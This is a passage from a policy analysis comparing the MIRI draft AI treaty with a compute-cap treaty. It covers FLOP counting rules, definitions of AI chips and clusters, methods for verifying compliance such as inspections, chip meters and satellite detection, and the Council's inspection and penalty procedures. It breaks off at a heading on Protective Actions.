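The MIRI draft's training limits would affect most hospitals only if they developed a large imaging model. They could train freely below 10²² FLOP, but above that they would have to give the technical body access to all the training code and data, including patients' scans, and wait for written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The draft requires supervised, logged access and protection against copying. It also lets the technical body grant medical projects a presumption of approval. The compute-cap treaty starts regulating at 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of MIRI's figure, and its rules apply to users as well as developers, so a hospital that bought such a model would have to show that it followed the required safeguards.

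The two treaties also count FLOP differently, so their identical caps of 10²⁴ are not the same limit. The compute-cap treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, whereas MIRI takes the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw count. Take a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers, and convert between formats in proportion to the number of bits:

- MIRI draft: the 16-bit equivalent is 1.5 × 10²⁴ and the raw number is 3 × 10²⁴, so the run counts as 3 × 10²⁴ and is illegal.
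- Compute-cap treaty: the 32-bit equivalent is 0.75 × 10²⁴, so the run is legal.

Even the second result overstates how well the compute-cap treaty would hold up, because the treaty contains no conversion rule. A company's lawyers could argue that a run with no 32-bit operations used zero FLOP.

MIRI's rule is much better but has a small ambiguity. Developers often mix number formats within a run, and the draft doesn't specify whether to apply "whichever is higher" to the whole run or to each operation. A run of 7 × 10²³ operations, half of them 32-bit and half 8-bit, would come to 8.75 × 10²³ FLOP if counted as a whole, which is within the cap, but 1.05 × 10²⁴ if counted operation by operation, which exceeds it.

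### Chips, clusters and gaming cards

The MIRI draft leaves the exact definition of "AI chips" to an annex. The draft's general description includes GPUs, the graphics processors found in gaming computers, and may also cover other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Scher and colleagues say that there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, and that they rely on the total capacity of a group of chips instead.

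That works for Article V, which lets groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents stay where they are, but not for provisions with no minimum capacity. Article VI requires the technical body to track all newly produced AI chips until somebody installs them in a declared cluster. If a gaming card counts as an AI chip, no shop could sell a new one to the public. Article V also requires 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, even within a country. Scher and colleagues do not appear to want either result. In their commentary, they discuss monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent, and putting that figure into the articles would exempt most gamers.

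The compute-cap treaty defines "advanced hardware" as powerful chips that people can use to build systems above 10²¹ FLOP, but it sets no time limit, so the definition could cover a gaming card. A card that performs 50 trillion 32-bit operations a second would reach 10²¹ operations in about 230 days of constant running.

A chip cluster is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined memory of 1,280 GB. MIRI explains in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that it added the memory limit in April 2026 after studying how someone might spread illegal training across many small sites. Article II on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website still lacks that limit, so negotiators who start from that text would be using a definition MIRI has since corrected.

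Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if they work on a task together, or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

The GB200 NVL72 is an easy case, and the draft names it as an example. It is a server the size of a large cabinet, with 72 chips that are each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, or about 180 H100-equivalents in total. A useful definition has to cover it, because one of these machines, using 8-bit numbers and with its chips busy half the time, would reach 10²² FLOP in about 15 hours and the banned 10²⁴ in about nine weeks.

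A room with ten gaming cards is well below the limit. But a hall with a hundred gaming computers, each with a 16 GB card, holds 1,600 GB of memory and is a covered chip cluster even if the machines aren't connected, because the cards are in the same place. The draft's examples include three H100 servers "residing in the same building", which suggests that a building counts as one place. The residents' computers in a large block of flats could then count as a cluster. Adding a test of ownership or control would fix this, although an evader could then split ownership of the chips on paper.

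The bandwidth test has a similar flaw. The draft defines bandwidth as the sum of the bandwidth between separate machines, but doesn't specify how many machines to include. If officials add up a whole network, thirty homes with connections of one gigabit a second exceed 25 gigabits a second, and most of a city's computers would count as a single cluster. Scher and colleagues clearly mean something closer to the connection between individual machines, and negotiators should state that in the text.

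The training cap does not cover a conventional weather model, but the cluster rules cover the computer that runs it. The draft lists "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster, though an old one might fall below 16 H100-equivalents, in which case the example would conflict with the formula. Otherwise the weather service would have to register its machine and accept monitoring. Article VII on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggests easing this burden by restricting the number formats that chips may use. Weather simulations usually need 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, whereas developers train AI largely with 8-bit and 16-bit ones, so the restriction could hinder training without stopping forecasts.

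### Grades for the main terms

The table notes each term's main fault as well as its grade.

| Term | MIRI draft | Compute-cap treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI | Written in full, but too broad for the research rules | Written in full, as six alternatives |
| ASI | Written in full, with a presumption in place of a test | Partly written: no tasks and no standard for human level |
| Training run | Partly written: no rule for adding up successive runs | Absent |
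| FLOP | Written in full, apart from mixed formats | Partly written: no conversion from other formats |
| AI chips | Left to an annex | Partly written: "advanced hardware" has no time limit |
| Covered chip cluster | Written in full, but the location and bandwidth tests reach too far | Absent: "large concentrations" has no definition |

### Narrow terms and broad terms

An overly broad definition is easier to correct than an overly narrow one, because the people it wrongly covers complain and officials can write an exemption. The people who benefit from a gap in a narrow definition have every reason to keep quiet, so other governments may learn of the gap only after someone has used it. Scher and colleagues consider such gaps very serious because even one ASI would be too many. A government that thinks the danger is smaller or further off would accept more gaps to avoid restricting its hospitals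 and universities.

Broad terms also do harm that doesn't show up in complaints, since a researcher who drops a project because a lawyer is unsure about it may never apply for an exemption. Each exemption gives more discretion to the technical body, whose decisions either the United States or China can veto. A company from another country that competes with American or Chinese ones might reasonably doubt that it would get a fair hearing.

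Drafters can define AI broadly without imposing duties on software like spellcheckers if those duties begin only at a numerical minimum, such as 10²² FLOP or 16 H100-equivalents. Research has no comparable unit, because one person may need only an afternoon to find an idea that halves the cost of training.

Drafters could narrow the research rules in other ways. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules depend on the purpose for which people hold a chemical, and a similar test would protect the student with the delivery routes, who has no interest in superintelligence. Drafters could also restrict only methods for general-purpose models, which would let the hospital team improve how it chooses scans. But a better way to choose scans may also be a better way to choose text, and the team could publish it without knowing that.

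## Could compliance be checked with the methods that exist now?

Even if negotiators fixed the definitions so that Washington and Beijing agreed on what a covered chip cluster was, the two governments would still have to find the clusters and learn what people were running on them. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the rule that any place with enough computing power to break an agreement must be supervised. Under this rule, inspectors have to keep supervised chips from being used for prohibited work, follow new chips from the factory to a supervised site, and find the chips that already exist elsewhere.

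Koopmanschap and Barten counted 34 kinds of measure in eight proposals. Of these, 15 deal with supervised chips, 11 with new chips and only eight with hidden ones. They grouped nearly identical measures, so satellite photography in visible and in infrared light, for example, counts once.

They then used published evidence to assess whether each task would stay feasible as the computing needed for a violation shrank. The study leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors. It also doesn't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other had enforced the rules at home. That is a large omission for anyone applying the results to the MIRI draft, which has so many checks because the two governments don't trust each other.

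### Keeping supervised chips from banned training

Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, each party accepts continuous checks inside its declared facilities. The technical body can choose among six methods:

- inspectors on site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chips themselves
- declarations by the operator of what the chips have run
- reruns of some of that work, to test the declarations

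If these don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must confirm that they stay off.

Governments could start using inspectors and cameras now. Scher and Thiergart describe teams who visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also lists physical inspection among the methods ready for use. Other industries already accept this kind of monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world, and that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

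An inspector in a data center can see that the chips are there but not what they are computing. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so anyone checking compliance would have to distinguish inference from training.

Slowing the links between groups of chips would hinder training more than chatbot use. During training, chips constantly send each other corrections to the model's parameters, while a chatbot's answers are only text and need much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to the outside. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology and without seeing anyone's code. But under the MIRI draft's assumptions about chip speed, 128 H100s with no outside link would reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months and its post-training limit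 of 10²³ in nine days. Enforcing limits that low would require much smaller groups.

Another method is to infer what computers are doing from their power draw, network traffic and chip activity. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from these signs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, or about fifty errors in every thousand jobs. The operators in those tests were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who wants to mislead it. The same review found no published figures for how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm.

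The remaining method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, resembles a financial audit. The operator records every job. A verifier reruns a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and accepts the record if the results match. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run.

A low cap makes this audit very demanding. Under the draft's assumptions, a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days on H100s.

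| Size of data centre | Chip-days in a year | Largest share that can stay unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 H100s | 365,000 | 3.2 per cent |
| 100,000 H100s | 36.5 million | 0.03 per cent |

An ordinary crash or a badly kept log could exceed the second figure. The audit also depends on a jointly trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart themselves call a tall order.

Koopmanschap and Barten nonetheless expect that governments could do this, because they could always cut the power. The MIRI draft makes that easier by moving chips into fewer places, and it is the only one of the eight proposals to do so. Cutting the power would work for stopping prohibited training. But the draft also allows countries to keep using the AI they already have, and a government that joined for that reason would get little from a data centre that inspectors had switched off.

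### Checks built into chips or attached to them

Better technology could let more chips keep running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance without the others. It draws on published work and 18 interviews with experts.

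| Layer | How it works | What holds it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a record of its activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that the other side doesn't trust |
| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
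| Sensors outside the chip | Power meters and similar devices estimate total activity, and trusted computers rerun samples | Somebody must first build the sensors and the trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Results depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Results depend on how well people lie |
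| National intelligence | Each state uses its own agencies | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

The verification layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, since whistleblowers need no new equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their analysis covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Their cautious optimism therefore doesn't apply to a cluster of 17 H100s, which the MIRI draft would cover.

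*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the maturity of twenty chip-based mechanisms on a four-step scale from ready to speculative. Most of the ready ones supply records or administrative control, such as cloud companies' billing data and export rules. Treaty inspectors would most need meters on chips, proofs of what a chip has trained, and off-switches, and all of these still require research. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, so they are better evidence of the order of readiness than of exact dates.

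A meter would count a chip's operations, much as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Engineers have proposed three ways to build one:

- Put thousands of tiny security circuits on the chip. Each holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works and needs a signed licence to refill it. If the allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly. Ten thousand such circuits, at up to 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100.
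- Put a separate processor in a sealed case with the AI chip, where it watches everything that enters and leaves. It can count operations and enforce rules, and it erases its secret keys if anyone opens the case. Nobody has yet worked out how much it would slow the chip.
- Adapt the counters that the H100 already has. This would be the cheapest option but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging.

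Some of the necessary hardware is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 chip has a "confidential computing" mode that protects data while the chip processes it and can produce a signed report on the software running there. Nvidia designed it for cloud customers who don't trust other users of the same machine. Large training runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, and on the H100 generation the mode does not cover a job spread across several chips, although Nvidia has indicated that a later generation will.

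None of these designs would be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat a single chip's protection, but doing so thousands of times would be very expensive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues for chips that reveal interference rather than chips that nobody can open, which is close to the standard the IAEA applies to its seals. Inspectors would need to examine a sample of chips physically, so the technology would supplement access rather than replace it.

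Two estimates of how long this would take both draw their figures from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. Scher and colleagues give two to five years for development. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the longer schedule, eight years in all, would have ended in 2034. In the 2026 review, Ansari argues that chipmaking could by then have spread to too many countries for anyone to impose the feature. The review puts that point at about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones.

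Retrofitting could shorten the wait, because governments would not have to let old chips wear out. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the sealed processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. If work on that version had begun at once, it would be finishing about now. Scher and colleagues allow one to two years for retrofitting if governments already track the chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 nobody had manufactured the sealed processor or the chip with thousands of security circuits, or tested either against physical attack. The review covers only public work, so chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along.

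The delay especially affects Article VII of the MIRI draft, which lets sensitive sites, such as military data centres, admit fewer foreign inspectors and rely more on automated checks. A rival would most suspect a secret project at these sites, but the automated checks don't exist yet. Until they do, a party would have to let inspectors in, switch off the computers, or ask the other side to accept weaker assurance of compliance.

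### Following new chips from the factory

Tracking new chips is the most feasible of the three tasks. Article VI of the MIRI draft requires monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale until the chip is installed in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips. Chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, while sales to outsiders carry a presumption of refusal. Selling the machines that make chips requires the consent of the whole Executive Council, because a factory can keep producing for years after a country leaves the agreement.

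The small number of suppliers makes this practical. Besides TSMC and ASML, Koopmanschap and Barten point to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make, and to the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor, which no other company does on a scale comparable to TSMC's. They argue that a secret factory could not produce leading AI chips today because the process is too large and complicated. If tracking failed altogether, governments could halt production at the few essential sites. Like switching off a data centre, this is a reliable but costly last resort.

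The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for monitoring factories. It allowed thirteen years of inspections at former production sites, where inspectors at the gate could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Chips are harder to monitor because a box of them weighs little and inspectors can't judge a chip's abilities from the outside. Scher and colleagues suggest checking the amount of high-bandwidth memory, which for now distinguishes AI chips from the processors in phones.

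TSMC is based in Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement would let inspectors into TSMC without settling Taiwan's status. The proposal appears in the draft's commentary, but none of the articles provides for it.

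Parts of a system for tracking AI chips exist today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and customs data help analysts spot suspicious trade routes. But export controls apply at the point of sale, and officials cannot use them to confirm where a chip goes afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges that a register of chips would need engineering work but no scientific breakthrough.

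According to the same review, remote location checks are nearly ready. A server sends a message to a chip, which signs it and sends it back. Because nothing travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two, and replies to several servers narrow down the chip's location. Specialists quoted in the review expect a network of several dozen servers to cost less than $1 million over several years, a tiny fraction of the price of a single large data centre. However, the check works only if the chip's signing key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart think this would probably require better security than current chips have.

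Smuggling has already weakened the starting point for checking compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have reached China illegally. Belfield, who proposed the four institutions described earlier, considers such diversion small and insignificant. It could be insignificant for some purposes and still matter for monitoring. Even the low estimate would fill more than 6,000 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger from chips in general depends on how many are unsupervised, whatever their share of the world's total.

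### Finding the chips that already exist

If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search is the hardest of the three tasks, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first as the limit on computing falls.

The starting figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips produced, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them, but it had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres. It was looking for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so a government with access to tax, electricity and sales records should do much better.

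Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million with no known owner. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though nobody suggests that one owner has all of them. A cluster that large would be a hundred times the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find.

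The estimated threshold for detecting a data centre by satellite is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw some 10 megawatts. Facilities of that size need large cooling plants that look out of place beside a fairly small building, while smaller ones have equipment like that of ordinary commercial buildings. The evidence comes from one open project by Joshua Clymer, who trained software to pick out data centres in satellite images. In its test, the software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, a small sample ranging from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a single study can show that detection works at 10 megawatts but can't show that it fails at five, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues base the same figure on a general judgement of what such agencies can do.

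These figures also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out an undiscovered site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to keep secret.

A power company can see a 10-megawatt load but may not be able to tell from it whether the user is a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. There are also many more data centres to find at smaller sizes, with one estimate putting the number worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An outside government would need the local power company's cooperation to see its electricity records, whereas it can take satellite pictures without asking anyone.

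### The search timetable in the MIRI draft

Article V allows 120 days for consolidating chips, and within that time each party must also submit a register of every chip's location, type and serial number, and of how the chips are connected. The chips still belong to their owners. A large data centre can stay where it is, under supervision, while the owner of a small cluster may have to send the chips to a bigger site and use them over the internet. Inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Broken chips count as working until somebody certifies their destruction.

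An appendix to the same paper gives a different timetable, arranged by cluster size. For each size, the table also shows how long a cluster would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and how useful Scher and colleagues think satellite and aerial pictures would be.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline in the appendix | Satellite and aerial pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful |
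| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Not useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not useful |

From 10,000 downwards, each deadline falls just before a cluster of that size could finish a banned run started on the first day. This is a sensible order for the search, but it protects only against the smallest cluster in each group. A cluster of 9,000 would not have to be monitored until day 10, by which time it could have done more than seven times the permitted amount of training.

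The appendix also contradicts Article V. A government that followed the appendix's schedule would still be looking for clusters of 16 to 100 chips in the second year, and would have been in breach of the article's 120-day deadline since day 121. A rival could then accuse a state that was acting in good faith. The commentary on Article V gives a third schedule, which is staged and allows ten days for the very largest sites. Negotiators could fix this by writing the appendix's dates into the article and keeping the 120-day deadline for clusters of more than 100 chips.

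### From 10,000 chips down to 16

The smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider reliably detectable is 625 times the MIRI limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit will be difficult to enforce. They think finding data centres of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, finding those of 1,000 is uncertain, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

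Under the proposal, governments would search for small clusters on the ground rather than from space. A state could order its citizens to report every cluster above the limit, then compare the reports with the sales records of chipmakers and server companies. It could also interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, investigate the black market, and send police to suspicious addresses. Governments could buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to a supervised site. They would also pay for broken chips so that nobody repairs them later. International inspectors would accompany the domestic teams and check samples of the records.

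Article X also protects informants. Parties may not punish people who report violations in good faith, and confidentiality agreements that would silence them are void. Other parties must offer them and their families asylum. The nuclear inspection system has no such explicit protection. Parties can still use satellites and other national surveillance, and they promise not to interfere with it or conceal anything from it. Interviews with researchers are mainly for checking the research bans, but they could also reveal hidden chips.

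This answer is convincing when a government is looking for chips owned by a company, a university or a criminal. Few people own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips, and most of those chips have passed through traceable sellers. The answer is much less convincing when the government itself owns the chips, because it controls the police, the sales records and the power company, and decides which technicians outsiders may meet. Scher and colleagues call this a significant challenge and rely on foreign intelligence and challenge inspections to meet it.

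Under the draft, once the Executive Council has approved a challenge inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. But the draft allows only 20 such inspections a year in any one country. If a large country had 1,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, visiting each one once would take 50 years. Inspectors could not search at random, so they would depend on whistleblowers and intelligence services to tell them where to go. Small sites employ fewer people and have fewer neighbours who notice them, so human sources become scarcer at about the same site size as satellite evidence does.

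Small sites are also slow, which is the best argument for accepting the remaining risk. Sixteen H100s, the draft's smallest cluster, need two years to reach the main limit. They need only 73 days to reach the limit on post-training, so their slowness protects that limit much less. The most worrying sites have between about 100 and 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are too small for satellites to find reliably, but the smallest could complete a banned run in four months and the largest in little more than a day. A site of 10,000 that went undetected for a year could do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 300 times the main limit. Several hidden sites might also work together, since developers have begun to train models over ordinary internet connections.

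Compliance with a higher cap would be much easier to check. Under the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, for example, a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to complete a banned run. Today's satellites and a modest number of inspectors might then be enough, at least until better algorithms made the cap too high. However, a higher cap would also let every developer legally train with far more computing power.

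The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for starting with what inspectors can find. They still want the lower cap because they think one secret success anywhere could kill everyone. A government that shares this view would accept imperfect checks on small clusters rather than have no rule at all. A government that worries mainly about rivals gaining an advantage might refuse to sign until someone could inspect the other side's military data centres. In 2026, the available method for inspecting those was still to send a person.

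## Who would decide, and what would happen to a country that broke the rules?

In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council makes most of the decisions about where inspectors go and what happens if they find a forbidden project. Its first members are the United States and China. The Council approves challenge inspections, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the Coalition Technical Body. All of these decisions need every member's agreement. Any single member can also veto a decision of the technical body.

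Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they think no agreement could work without both countries, and an agreement is easier to update when few governments have to approve the change. Their commentary compares the Council to the Board of Governors of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That board actually belongs to the IAEA, has 35 member states, and can decide by majority vote.

### Running the technical body

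The Director-General serves for four years and can serve a second term, but the Council can recall them early. The technical body has seven divisions, for chip tracking, chip use, research controls, shared intelligence, reviews of models, finance and legal compliance. It has no intelligence service. Scher and colleagues say that an international body with an intelligence service strong enough to reassure governments would be unprecedented, and that governments afraid of ASI would watch each other anyway.

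The consensus rule also affects routine administration. If the United States and China could not agree on a Director-General, the post would stay empty. Only the Director-General can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, so the draft's fastest procedure would be unavailable during a vacancy. Council members alone fund the technical body, in shares that the Council decides. Article III has no rule that keeps last year's budget running if they disagree, so either government could stop the body's work by withholding its consent.

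Article III doesn't specify how many people the technical body would employ. The number could be large, because inspectors would have to check chips continuously and approve every training run above 10²² FLOP in person. With two resident inspectors at each site, as at American nuclear power plants, a thousand declared facilities would need two thousand inspectors. The article also doesn't name a headquarters or give the staff legal immunity. Inspectors would want that immunity before they questioned a powerful government's military. MIRI expects representatives of every signatory to staff the division that polices research.

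Article III contains no procedure for adding a Council member. A change to the governance structure requires an amendment, so either founding member could keep a candidate out. Each new member would get the same veto as the others, so a Council of five would have five governments that could each block an inspection. MIRI describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" American and Chinese. Scher and colleagues accept that the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other rich or well-armed states, will join only if the agreement serves their interests. They leave the allocation of Council seats to negotiation.

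Other parties could raise concerns, ask for inspections, recommend amendments and attend the review conferences. The Council could also invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information. But they would have no assembly to vote in. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a member whose doubts about another state are still unresolved after 60 days can request a special session of the conference of all members.

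Taiwan would have even less say. Under the plan, it would accept inspections without joining, as it does for nuclear material. It would have many of a party's duties but could not file a complaint or request an inspection, since Articles X and XI give those rights only to parties. China would vote on decisions that affected Taiwan's chip factories. The American veto would give Taiwan some protection for as long as Washington chose to use it. Negotiators could give Taiwan the right to be heard before the Council made any decision about its factories.

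### Two earlier designs

The compute-cap treaty relies on national governments until its members create the promised agency. Miotti's draft would set up a hotline between national leaders and calls for states to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Reports of suspected dangerous projects would go to the Security Council. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France are permanent members and can each veto any measure there, so the American or Chinese government could block action on a report about one of its own companies.

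The planned agency's research on highly powerful AI could conflict with Article II, which bans developing systems above the cap and makes no exception for the agency. A member state that hosted the agency's laboratory would seem to be breaking the treaty.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* solves that problem by making the international body the only legal builder of advanced AI. Its members would order cloud companies to block training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and check that other members did the same. They would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to non-members and to members that broke the rules. The proposal deliberately omits the detailed rules needed to enforce the ban. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends the consortium, and says a global compute cap would let it study dangerous AI without being caught in a race.

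The consortium would work in a highly secure facility, isolated from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Staff would undergo background checks and be barred from moving to similar projects. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and build stronger ones only after showing that they were safe. Members would share the results, such as medical discoveries. To keep the work secret while allowing broad membership, many states could join the moratorium under the proposal while few took part in the most advanced research.

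MAGIC has more to offer a small country than the MIRI draft, which mostly offers security and supervised access to existing AI. But MAGIC would also require governments to trust one laboratory with technology they have agreed is too dangerous for anyone else. Finke thinks a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member state, so it would be unusual for governments to want one. MIRI's technical body would test other people's models but build none, so nobody would gain a superintelligence by taking control of it.

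### From a complaint to an inspection

Suppose American analysts suspect China of hiding a data centre. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, the United States would notify China, the Director-General and the Council of its concern. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long for AI.

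If the explanation doesn't satisfy Washington, it can ask the Council for help. The Council may then share what it knows, hold closed technical sessions or have the technical body collect more documents. Washington can also request a challenge inspection, and Article X seems to let it do so immediately, without waiting for the explanation, if it has credible information. If Washington waited the full five days and the Council approved an inspection that same day, inspectors might not enter until the sixth. Under the draft's assumptions about chip speed, about 2,000 H100s could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

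The larger difficulty is that a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Council, which includes China and the United States. Either country could therefore block any inspection of its own territory or that of a friendly country.

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's Executive Council stops it. A state that suspects another sends its request to the council and the Director-General at the same time, and the Director-General begins preparing a team once the request is in order. The council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, and can do so only if three quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state takes part in the vote.

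| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If the council does nothing | No inspection | The inspection goes ahead |
| Votes | Every member must vote in favour | Three quarters of members must vote against |
| The suspected state | Votes if it is on the Council | Has no vote |
| Choice of inspectors | Both states must approve them | The Director-General appoints them |
| Speed of access | 24 hours after the Council's decision | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 36 hours from arrival in the country to the edge of the site |

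The MIRI draft could be slower than it looks, because its 24 hours start only when the Council has decided, and the Council has no deadline. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the clock starts without a vote. The MIRI draft would also let any state, on the Council or not, delay a visit by rejecting the inspectors, unless the technical body had already persuaded it to approve a list of them.

If the MIRI draft copied the Convention's voting rule, any inspection that one of the Council's two members requested of the other would go ahead, because nobody would be left to vote. That would suit a government worried about cheating, but one worried about espionage might refuse to sign. The Convention reassures governments worried about espionage by letting the inspected state shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. After an abusive request, its council also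 considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs.

By 2021, 24 years after the Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. States may have been deterred from cheating, or they may have been unwilling to make such a public accusation. The Convention's rule shows that governments will agree to give up a veto over inspections, but not that they will request them.

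Article X of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires the United States and China to check each other's compliance independently, using their own intelligence agencies. The technical body must give both governments everything it receives or produces, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. It may not filter any of this, so neither government would have to trust its conclusions.

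The inspection arrangements work well at declared sites. American and Chinese inspectors would already be there, because medium-sized training runs need their approval, and both governments could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The arrangements work much less well at hidden sites, which are the main reason for having challenge inspections. American satellites might photograph a suspicious building in China, but nothing in Article X would let American inspectors enter it if Beijing objected.

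A simple fix would be to let the United States and China each inspect the other a fixed number of times a year without asking the Council. The 1987 missile treaty and START I, which the draft uses as precedents, left verification to the two parties and did not make inspections depend on a council's vote. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so the total number need not change.

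### Penalties short of force

If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require more monitoring or tighter limits on a state's AI work, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's term for sabotage, seizure and military force. Violations include hiding chips, but also punishing a whistleblower or revealing a whistleblower's identity without good reason.

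Finding that a country broke the rules also requires consensus. The Council could order a small country to surrender its chips, but it could not find against the United States or China unless the accused government agreed. A small country's best protection would be a disagreement between those two governments. Scher and colleagues defend this inequality as a reflection of geopolitical reality, and great powers have similar privileges in the UN Security Council. A smaller state might still object to accepting rulings from two governments that can each block a finding against themselves.

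The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members take serious cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and Scher and colleagues say their Council could do the same. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only recommend sanctions.

The draft sets no penalty for refusing inspectors. Article XII lists the articles whose violation can justify Protective Actions, and Article X, which covers inspections, isn't among them. A state that refused an inspection approved by the Council would break the agreement, but other governments would still need credible evidence of a forbidden project before they could use force under Article XII. Negotiators could close this gap by counting a refusal as evidence, though a refusal alone would be weak grounds for an attack, since states have other reasons to keep foreigners out of military sites.

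### Protective Actions

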